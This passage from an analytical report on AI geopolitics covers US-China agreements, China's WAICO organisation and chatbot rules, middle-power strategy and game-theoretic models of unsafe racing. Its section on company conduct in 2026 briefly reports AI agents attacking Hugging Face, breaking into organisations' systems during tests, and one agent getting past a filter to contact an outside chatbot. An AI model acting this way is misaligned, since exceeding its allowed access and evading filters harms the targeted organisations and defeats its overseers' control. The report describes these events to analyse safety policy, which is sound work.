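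A cap on computing power alone would repeat the weakness of SALT, so MIRI's draft also forbids research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips, since it would restrict what scientists may study and publish.

Enforcement starts with pressure short of force. If a state continued to pursue superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, the others could take "protective actions" against it, including sabotage or military attacks on its AI facilities. The draft keeps much of MAIM's threat but ties it to published limits and inspections, which would give a state a clearer idea of how to avoid an attack. However, a country that had never accepted those limits would probably see an attack as ordinary aggression, and if it had nuclear weapons, the danger of escalation discussed in the previous section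 would remain.

MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that even a modest expansion is close. VOA reports that he thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid a freeze on the other's terms.

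### Promises that a later government can break

In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A critic of large agreements might quote this remark against them, because even sincere leaders cannot bind their successors, as Jervis pointed out, and neither man can guarantee what he himself will do once his country is stronger.

The political scientist James Fearon made this difficulty central to the study of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He called it a commitment problem. Two states may know of a bargain that both prefer to fighting and still fight, because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it after the balance of power changes.

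Suppose states A and B have to divide benefits worth 100. In a confrontation, each has an even chance of taking everything and pays a cost of 10, so each expects 40. Both would do better by agreeing to take 50 each. But B knows that within a year A's AI will reduce B's chance of winning to 20%. A could then reopen the agreement, and if the two evenly split what they save by avoiding a confrontation, B would get only 20. B therefore prefers a confrontation now, which is worth 40 to it. A may sincerely offer a permanent even split, and both would gain if A kept to it, but B has no way to hold A to that offer.

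Superintelligence is an extreme case because it could shift power by a large amount very quickly. A slowdown does not remove the problem if either side can end it. If state A stops training but keeps its data centres intact, it could start again in days, perhaps with months of unpublished ideas to try, and state B might fall behind before it could respond. Each side would then have a reason to prepare for the other's exit, and those preparations could look like cheating.

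One reply is that the argument counts much more against large agreements than small ones. A government that reports an accident today does not make itself weaker next year, so its rival has nothing to exploit. In the example, B prefers to wait as long as its chance of winning stays above 40%, and incident notices and shared test methods are unlikely to change that chance much. This is a good defence of the channel agreed in September, but if it is right, limited agreements work partly because they do not restrict the most dangerous competition.

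Supporters of larger agreements try instead to keep the possible shift small. If leaving the agreement is slow and visible, B can match A before A gains a decisive lead. Suppose B's chance would then fall only to 45%. B could expect 45 from a later bargain, more than from a confrontation now, so it would wait. SALT benefited from this, since missile silos take a long time to build and satellites can see them. The equivalent for AI would be to keep large clusters under observation or partly disabled, so that restarting them takes months. This depends on whether inspectors could do it reliably.

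Repeated dealings may help too. If each side limits its AI for a short period and continues only if the other has complied, neither risks much at any one time. But Fearon warned in a later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), that states expecting a long future together are more willing to keep an agreement but also bargain harder over its terms, because they will have to live with them for years. In AI, the hardest term to settle may be who is ahead when the limits begin.

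Formal treaties are also easier to leave than their wording suggests. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002 and a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, giving six months' notice each time. MIRI's draft also allows withdrawal, but a departing state must first help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build the dangerous systems the agreement bans. This largely removes the advantage of leaving, so it addresses Fearon's problem more directly than a promise to stay would. But a government that signed would give up the option of racing later, even if it came to believe that its partners were cheating. The country that expects to win such a race would lose the most by signing, and at present that is probably the United States.

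## China's proposal and the options of middle powers

An agreement between the United States and China would bind only those two governments, but it would also affect some 190 others. Most of those countries cannot train a frontier model or make the chips for one. China has sought their support since October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. In this short statement of principles, China promises all countries access to AI and a say in the rules for it, whatever their system of government.

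### What China offers countries without chips

The Initiative starts from national sovereignty. It says that companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law, and that no government should use AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's politics. It also says that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and therefore opposes exclusive groups, monopolies and one-sided measures that disrupt the supply chain. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before the Initiative was released, though the text doesn't name the United States. The Initiative supports talks within the United Nations on an international institution for AI, with a larger voice for developing countries. It also asks governments to test systems according to their risk and to keep AI under human control, but these requests are not binding.

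Premier Li Qiang presented a more practical document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, in Shanghai in July 2025. Its thirteen points cover matters such as data centres, clean power, open-source models, technical standards and sharing information about threats. He also proposed a new international organisation based in Shanghai.

These principles address real worries. Zambia has one vote in the UN General Assembly, the same as the United States, but no seat in the G7. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from a Brussels regulation think tank, notes that forums where governments and AI companies meet usually admit fewer states, mostly from the Global North. The principle of equal access gives Zambia grounds to object when the United States decides who may buy chips, and the principle of sovereignty suggests that a Chinese supplier will not ask about Zambia's elections.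 According to Geopolitical Monitor, the attraction is more practical than ideological, since Chinese infrastructure comes with financing, ready-to-run systems and templates for governing them.

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the organisation Li proposed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Russia, Belarus and Myanmar, but also Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so the signatories are not all autocracies. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no member of the G7 or the EU signed. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu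 Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress ratified the agreement on 6 November. Three days later the foreign ministry's spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that work to get it running would continue. The Russian government accepted the agreement on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for Russia's own resolution, so the treaty itself may still need acceptance by other countries before it takes effect.

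WAICO's relationship to the UN is ambiguous. It is legally independent, but its founding agreement invokes the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls WAICO a push to shape governance outside the UN system, although Beijing says it wants the UN at the centre. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative.

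So far, China's practical offer is small. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Spread evenly over about 130 countries, that is seven or eight people per country each year. That could help a ministry with no AI specialists, but it is too few people to build an industry.

### A chatbot in Hangzhou

China regulates AI at home in much more detail than its diplomacy suggests. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. If the service could influence public opinion, as a general chatbot could, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

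A technical standard from 2024 sets out what this involves. The company samples each source of training data and drops any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It then tests the chatbot with questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The listed risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. Filing works much like licensing, because the company cannot properly launch its service until officials accept the filing. They had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

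Since September 2025 the company has also had to label its chatbot's output, with a notice people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when a post is, or may be, AI-generated.

Since 15 July 2026, further rules have applied to chatbots that imitate a human personality, such as AI companions. The regulator's December 2025 draft proposed requiring providers to make clear that the user is talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatens suicide.

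### What the two systems share

Much of China's approach resembles the EU's AI Act, which also imposes duties before release and requires labels and disclosure. China goes further in one respect, since its developers must wait for the regulator, while European developers mostly assess their own products.

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The provider of a high-risk system usually checks itself | The provider of a public chatbot tests it and files with the regulator |
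| Synthetic content | Providers mark it, and publishers disclose deepfakes | Providers label it twice, and platforms check |
| Political speech | Developers have no duty to support official doctrine | Chatbots must respect "core socialist values" |
| Challenging the state | Independent courts can overrule a public authority | Citizens can sue agencies, but courts answer to the Communist Party |

The two systems also share a gap. China's generative AI rules exempt models that a developer does not offer to the Chinese public, and the EU's Act barely applies to models that a foreign laboratory keeps internal.

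CERRE finds concern for fundamental rights largely absent from Chinese AI policy, which is truer of the national economic plans than of the law. China's 2021 data protection law lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision seriously affects their interests. A job applicant in Shanghai who is rejected by an automated system therefore has a claim against the employer, as one in Madrid does.

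The difference is larger when the government itself makes the decision. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the state from using SyRI, a system that flagged possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life. A Chinese court is very unlikely to stop a surveillance programme that the Party wants. China's chief justice publicly rejected judicial independence in 2017. The Chinese review that protects a chatbot's users from fraud or discrimination also enforces censorship, and users cannot appeal to an independent body.

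Turbov argues that governments should accept "functional equivalence", meaning that different rules can achieve the same result. For example, APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, relies on officials to authorise decisions made with AI, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. The idea is promising for cooperation, but it does not work for every rule. Europe and China could probably treat each other's content labels as equivalent. They could not do so for the right to contest a decision by the state, because the results differ.

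### Influence on both sides

Critics read China's proposal as a bid for influence. Geopolitical Monitor compares it to the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Data centres, networks and service contracts would tie buyers to Chinese technology, and standards that China helped to write would make that technology harder to replace. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu sees the 2025 plan as a way to make China's state-led approach respectable abroad. WAICO could do this without issuing binding rules if officials from dozens of countries train in Shanghai on Chinese systems.

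China replies that American chip controls do the same for the United States. In his July speech, Xi objected to stretching the concept of national security in AI and to placing one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The reply has some merit, because deciding who may buy the best chips gives a government more power over other countries than offering seminars to their officials, and American supporters of AI exports say openly that they want the world to depend on American technology. Davutoğlu likewise finds that both countries use their policies to pursue control, legitimacy and influence.

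But the reply shows only that both powers seek influence. It doesn't make dependence on China safer for a buyer, and Beijing's restrictions on rare earths have shown that it too will use such dependence when it has a reason. A principle of sovereignty that protects Zambia from foreign pressure also protects a government that uses imported cameras to follow its opponents, so the principle isn't neutral between a government and its people.

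### One supplier or two

Middle powers are states with influence but no leading frontier AI industry, such as Canada, Japan, Brazil or the larger EU members. Their simplest choice is to side with one supplier. A country that builds on the full American stack gets the strongest models, possibly with American loans, and its engineers have to learn only one system. A country that chooses China gets low prices and open models that nobody can switch off. Either way, the country loses bargaining power once switching becomes expensive and has little protection if its supplier quarrels with it.

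Buying from both works like insurance. In a hypothetical case, a government pays $5 million a year to keep a second system ready, which would reduce its losses from a sudden cut-off from $100 million to $20 million. The second system is worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off in any year exceeds 6.25%. After the American cut-off of June 2026, few governments could assume that chance is zero.

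Southeast Asia has gone furthest in working with all sides. Turbov describes how ASEAN, the region's association of states, works with the United States on compatible standards, with China on the Global AI Governance Initiative, and with India on building skills and infrastructure, without adopting any of their programmes. It is also developing its own cybersecurity, because a country whose power grid depends on one foreign AI system will find it hard to disagree with the supplier. At least seven of ASEAN's eleven members have signed the WAICO agreement, while Singapore has joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership.

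The African Union had already insisted that Africans write their own AI policies when, in 2024, it called for global rules to reflect the perspectives of the Global South. Brazil has combined several approaches. Its Senate passed an AI bill in 2024 that borrows from European law, and the country later helped found WAICO.

Buying from both powers works only as long as both tolerate it. The United States already uses export licences to decide which advanced chips reach Southeast Asian data centres, and it could require buyers to exclude Chinese equipment. The strategy also gives a country access to AI but no say in how American or Chinese developers build it.

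### The European countermodel

A May 2026 CERRE report by the Montreal law professor Pierre Larouche advises the EU to take a third course and form a "credible countermodel" with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries.

Larouche compares governments by how far the state controls AI and whether private power is held by a few companies or shared among many. In China the state is strong and companies serve its goals. He thinks the US is moving the same way, because its 2025 Action Plan treats everything from chips to models as a national asset in a race, which departs from Bradford's picture of a market-driven America. The EU's AI Act puts strong public control over a few powerful companies. Larouche recommends moderate public control and many competing suppliers, because he thinks officials and dominant firms both make mistakes, and those mistakes do less damage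 when no single actor steers the technology.

He rejects the alternative of building a European AI empire. The EU trails in chips, software and leading talent, and no institution in Brussels could direct industry as Beijing does. Europeans also have more to gain from using AI throughout their economy than from owning the most famous AI companies. The other middle powers have similar aims but have mostly avoided new AI laws. AI would cause harm in their countries while much of the profit goes abroad, but strict rules would burden their own small firms most.

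In the proposed partnership, the EU would contribute its competition law and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 law that restrains the largest online platforms. The partners would keep trade open among themselves and share the cost of becoming less dependent on the United States and China. They would support open models, so that AI becomes a commodity that a hospital or a carmaker can buy from many sellers.

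Amazon and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project, but its advice does not consistently favour them. Tougher competition enforcement would hurt both companies. A market with many interchangeable models might suit Amazon, which sells access to a range of models through its cloud.

The plan is better suited to spreading AI than to protecting people from it. Larouche expects a larger bloc to strengthen the rights-based approach, but he also wants the EU to play down the AI Act's broad reach across industries, and the partners he proposes prefer voluntary guidelines. The position they could most easily agree on could be weaker than current European law. He concedes that many small suppliers are harder for officials to monitor than a few large ones, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model once it has been released.

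### What the coalition could withhold

A coalition of buyers has leverage if it can refuse something the leading powers want and withstand the consequences. Its largest asset is its market. The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Singapore together have almost 700 million people and an economy roughly the size of that of the United States.

Suppose that an American developer would earn $10 billion a year in these countries, and that their testing and documentation rules would cost it $1 billion. It would comply. If the countries instead demanded that it delay its next frontier model everywhere, and it expected the delay to cost it $30 billion, it would leave. These countries can therefore use access to their markets to get safer products and more information, but probably not to slow the race.

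Leaving would also hurt the coalition, whose companies would lose the best models. The case for having many suppliers is strongest here, because good substitutes make a refusal less damaging. But many of the best open models are now Chinese, as CERRE acknowledges, so a coalition that broke with American suppliers could come to rely more on China. Competition law also works slowly. CERRE reports that no major European case in the digital sector had directly concerned AI, although the Commission opened investigations in December 2025 into how Meta and Google treat AI rivals and publishers.

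Chipmaking equipment gives the coalition a more powerful threat, but one it would find hard to carry out. CERRE counts semiconductors among the EU's severe weaknesses, which is true of making advanced chips but not of making the machines. The coalition would include the home countries of ASML and Tokyo Electron. But ASML sells to factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so an embargo would first hurt friendly countries and Europe's own chip supply. Factories could keep using their existing machines, at least until they needed parts or repairs. Washington also claims control over the machines' export because they contain American components. So far the Dutch government has restricted sales under American pressure and has not used them as leverage against Washington. The threat might still discourage the United States from an extreme step, such as permanently cutting Europe off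 from AI.

Talent offers the least leverage. Britain and Canada have trained many leading researchers, but a democracy cannot forbid them from taking jobs in California. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London but belongs to an American company. Better funding and more computing power might keep more researchers at home, which would strengthen the coalition over time but would not give it a threat to use in bargaining.

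The coalition would also have to stay together while Washington offered its members separate deals. Suppose each of the five partners can take a separate deal worth 2 or hold out for a joint deal worth 3, and that if any partner defects, those who held out get nothing. Each partner should then hold out only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that all four others will too. If they decide independently, each of the four has to be about 90% likely to hold out. Japan and the United Kingdom, like Singapore, already belong to Pax Silica, which does not prevent them from working with the EU but makes such confidence harder to justify. The partners could make the coalition less fragile by starting with projects that are useful even if one partner leaves, such as common safety tests or shared data centres.

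## Does rivalry make developers cut safety?

Every strategy described so far depends on what developers do when a rival is close. If competition has little effect on testing, the EU can keep its rules and the United States can sell its technology widely without making an accident much more likely. If it leads developers to skip tests, governments need to know how strong the effect is and what would weaken it. Researchers can't rerun an AI race under different conditions to measure this, so much of the debate relies on mathematical models.

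### What a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that later papers have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

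Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by L. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the trailing team, or undercut it by taking fewer precautions. To win by undercutting, the trailing team must make up the whole lead, so its own safety must fall just below s − L, and winning is then worth about s − L. The trailing team does better by undercutting if s − L is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L/e.

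The leader therefore chooses L/e, or 1 if L/e is greater than 1, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give. It would lose the race if it took more precautions, and taking fewer would add to the risk of disaster with no benefit, because it is already winning.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
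| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity, and a policy that doubles both has no effect. Supporters of chip controls want to lengthen the lead. Supporters of limited agreements, or of sharing the benefits of AI, can be read as trying to reduce enmity, because a state has less to fear from losing if it expects the winner to leave it secure and let it use the technology.

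The risk also falls if precautions slow a team down less. If complete precautions slow a team only half as much, the leader can double its precautions and still stay ahead, and the 70% chance of disaster in the first row falls to 40%. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can do much to reduce the slowdown, because it depends largely on the technology, but they suggest favouring lines of research in which taking risks gains little.

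Adding competitors can also increase the risk. If enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.8, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average chance of disaster of 45% with two teams and 70% with five, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink as more teams join. According to the literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. These results count in favour of merging projects and against the hope that many competing suppliers would make frontier development safer.

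The model assumes that precautions slow development, so it cannot be evidence that they do. It also assumes that the team with the best score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that no team can wait or make an agreement. If two teams are exactly level, the formula predicts no safety and certain disaster, even if their enmity is slight. That is a reason to treat the numbers as indicating the direction of an effect and not as forecasts.

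### Luck and secrecy

In real research the better team sometimes loses. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds this to the model with a number for how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably the better performer wins. If one state's performance is 0.1 better than its rival's, it wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 62% at 5 and 99% at 50. In a race that depends mostly on luck, skipping a test gains a state very little, so it skips fewer. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks a small lead will decide the race will skip more tests than the situation justifies.

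It is less clear whether rivals should know about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can be safer if they don't. In the two-team example above, the chance of disaster is 10% if neither team knows either team's capability, 40% if each knows only its own, and 45% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race, as it could if it saw a rival just ahead.

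Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but harder if they learn they are close. In one of their worked examples, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above 6.

The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles, the United States had developed 40. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of that build-up. Disclosure had the opposite effect when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957. The launch publicly showed that the race was close and led Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as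 urgent. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's model, so they do not test it independently.

These models do not make a general case against inspections, because each state in them chooses its safety once and cannot respond to what its rival does next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change their speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms are level, they both pause if their systems are only somewhat beyond what safety research can handle, and race if they are far beyond it. The firms can therefore hold back without a formal agreement if they do so early enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which reviews this kind of model, notes that hidden capabilities make such pacing harder to sustain. Inspections are therefore most useful when states can adjust to what they learn, and riskiest when they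 reveal a close race that nobody can slow.

### The danger of a frustrated rival

Armstrong's model implies that a longer lead is always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), finds that a longer lead can be more dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a cautious version, or deploy the most capable version it can build, which is the one it understands least. Either state can win or cause a disaster, even the one that is behind.

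If the trailing state is not very capable, or the two states are only moderately hostile, it does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high and the trailing state is fairly capable, it uses the technology despite the risk, because that is its best chance of winning. If it caught up, it could compete just as well with a version it understood better, so the risk of a shared disaster would fall. The leader may also deploy earlier to end the race before its rival causes an accident.

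This suggests that chip controls may do the most harm when they leave a rival behind, angry and still capable. If controls leave a rival with no realistic chance, it may decide not to gamble, and a rival that has caught up has room to be careful. An analyst who thinks China is a few months behind the United States should worry about this more than one who thinks it is several years behind.

The same model shows how safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most capable version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state holds back, and above 20%, both do. Research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall risk, because both states would start using a technology they had been avoiding.

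This matters for agreements to share safety methods, but it does not justify refusing them all. When enmity is high, the states may already be using the dangerous version, so making it safer helps. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share a safety improvement until it is large enough to make the technology much safer. Their results assume that each state knows how advanced the other is, that both consider a disaster worse than losing, and that knowledge grows at a rate neither can change. When the model allows several outcomes, they look at the one with the least risk, so real rivals could face more risk than the results suggest.

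*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such races. In each round, paired participants chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but increased a player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

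The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. People did not behave significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Those who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. A new experiment is needed to confirm these patterns. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

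### When only one side has rules

In American politics, the fear of losing the AI race has become an argument against regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. He asks whether deregulation would make a country more secure if the race were real, leaving aside whether it is.

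He says the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down substantially, and racing ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He denies all three. He argues that AI spreads too quickly for a lead to last, citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Weaker oversight also helps a country's enemies, who can use the same systems for disinformation and cyberattacks, and later perhaps for biological weapons. If every country makes this sacrifice, each ends up with fewer protections and no lasting advantage.

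His argument about security is the strongest, because it covers dangers that a country creates for itself. A lead over China would not protect Americans from a terrorist using an American model. His argument about lasting leads helps him less than it seems to. A narrow gap on performance tests need not mean a narrow gap in what matters militarily. And if the gap really is small, then by the formula above the pressure to cut corners is at its greatest, and a country could lose its lead by slowing down only a little. His claim that rules can speed up innovation relies partly on environmental regulation, which generally has small effects on competitiveness, according to one review he cites. That is encouraging, but a factory reducing its emissions is not in a race whose winner may dominate the others.

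Supporters of racing reply that if one side holds back, the other takes the lead. Armstrong and colleagues did not model regulation, but their model can be extended to test this reply. In the first row of the table, the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If a law required the leader, but not its rival, to keep its safety at 0.5 or more, the rival could win by choosing just under 0.2. It would do so because letting the leader win is worth nothing to it. The leader would lose the race, and the chance of disaster would rise to 80%.

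If the same law binds both teams, the rival cannot go below 0.5. The leader can then choose 0.8 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The same rule makes the race more dangerous if it binds only one team. This difference is a good reason to seek common rules, and it strengthens the racers' reply to strict rules that apply to only one country.

The reply depends on how much the rule slows development. If precautions slowed the leader half as much, it would choose a safety level of 0.6 on its own, and a law requiring 0.5 would give its rival no advantage. The reply also applies only to rules that slow frontier development. The EU's requirement to tell job applicants about a ranking system, for example, does not delay the training of a new model. Countries can therefore keep many such rules without an agreement with a rival, even if they cannot safely slow frontier development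 alone.

### Whether restraint can change the rival

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge racing on different grounds, arguing that it is not in a country's own interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They reconstruct the case for racing as the claims that AGI is possible soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who owns it, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. Supporters add that racing would bring AGI's large benefits sooner, and that researchers need powerful models to learn how to control them.

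Racing would make several kinds of disaster more likely, including loss of control, misuse, and a war that one side starts to stop the other from winning. Better technical safety would prevent only some of these. A treaty to reassure the losing side could help prevent war, for example, but it takes negotiation, which AI progress may not speed up much. Racing also leaves less time for technical work. If systems improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also much less useful if a country is unwilling to stop when a system fails one.

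Winning the race may also be worth less than racers think. Dominance might require a very long lead, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model these points by starting from a prisoner's dilemma and lowering the payoffs from mutual racing and from racing alone. State A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
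| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant. With these numbers, A never does worse by racing than by holding back, and A does better by racing if B races. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters and leave aside the possibility that human extinction would be far worse than a rival's dominance. If it is, and if racing alongside B makes extinction much more likely, A could be better off holding back even if B races. But the table alone does not show that a cautious state should stop racing.

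Their case depends more on the claim that A's restraint makes B less likely to race. Suppose B would be 90% likely to race if A raced. Racing would then be worth 1.2 to A on average. Holding back would be worth more only if it reduced the chance of B racing to below 60%. With these payoffs, restraint always has to cut that chance by more than a third to be worthwhile for A.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think rivalry might make developers cut safety, because of the security dilemma and because a state that races makes mutual restraint look hopeless. They also doubted that such a race had begun, and they want states to use agreements and deterrence to make racing less attractive. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. A supporter of racing could accept nearly all of their account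 of the risks and still disagree about how likely the rival is to race regardless, which nobody has measured.

### What companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. The policy is unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety commitments, because it makes the company's lead an explicit condition for pausing.

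A few months later, OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

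On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

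These decisions are hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom, in which a company never slows down while it has competitors. But they do not show that competition is harmless. Each pause followed an incident involving the company's own systems that threatened its reputation and perhaps its legal position, so stopping was in its own interest. The summer pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the work. A company might accept such a delay but refuse one long enough for competitors to overtake it. We also do not know how many tests the companies had skipped earlier because of competition, since skipped tests leave little public record.

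The pauses also fit more than one model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms stop when their systems have moved somewhat beyond what safety research can handle, and agents escaping their controls fit that description fairly well. In Armstrong's model, a company with a comfortable lead or little enmity towards its competitors would be careful anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what each company believed about its rivals when it paused.

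Employees have also addressed the subject in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which is separate from Amodei's similarly titled essay. An employee risks much less by signing a letter than a company would by losing its lead, so the letter is better evidence of what the signatories want than of what their managers would do. Staff can still influence a company, because skilled researchers who object to its conduct can leave for a competitor. Researchers in a secret government project would be less free to leave.

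### From companies to states

Rendall and colleagues point out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is much harder beyond a state's borders. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

Enmity is probably also greater between states than between companies. A company that falls behind may lose customers and investors, whereas a government may fear for the country's independence. With a lead of 0.1, Armstrong's formula gives a safety level of 0.5 if enmity is 0.2, but only 0.1 if enmity is 1. Two companies could therefore pause after an accident while their governments, separated by the same lead, would carry on.

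Governments do have one reason to be more careful than companies, because a disaster that killed thousands of citizens would hurt a government far more than it could hurt a company's shareholders. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this concern to be stronger in democracies, partly because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. In their model, though, a democracy is less careful when it races against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut more corners. This result assumes that autocracies mind disasters less, and research on wartime casualties is only indirect evidence about AI. A ruling party that fears unrest could also have strong reasons to prevent an accident at home.

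The company pauses do not show how the US or Chinese government would act if it had a dangerous system and thought the other was a month behind.

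## Do European rules spread, and what do they cost?

A rule that slows one competitor is much less of a handicap if the others adopt it too, and the EU relies on its market to persuade them to. Enough companies and parliaments have now reacted to the AI Act to show how far its rules have spread. The cost is harder to measure because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so economists have studied older laws instead.

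### Ninety-six companies

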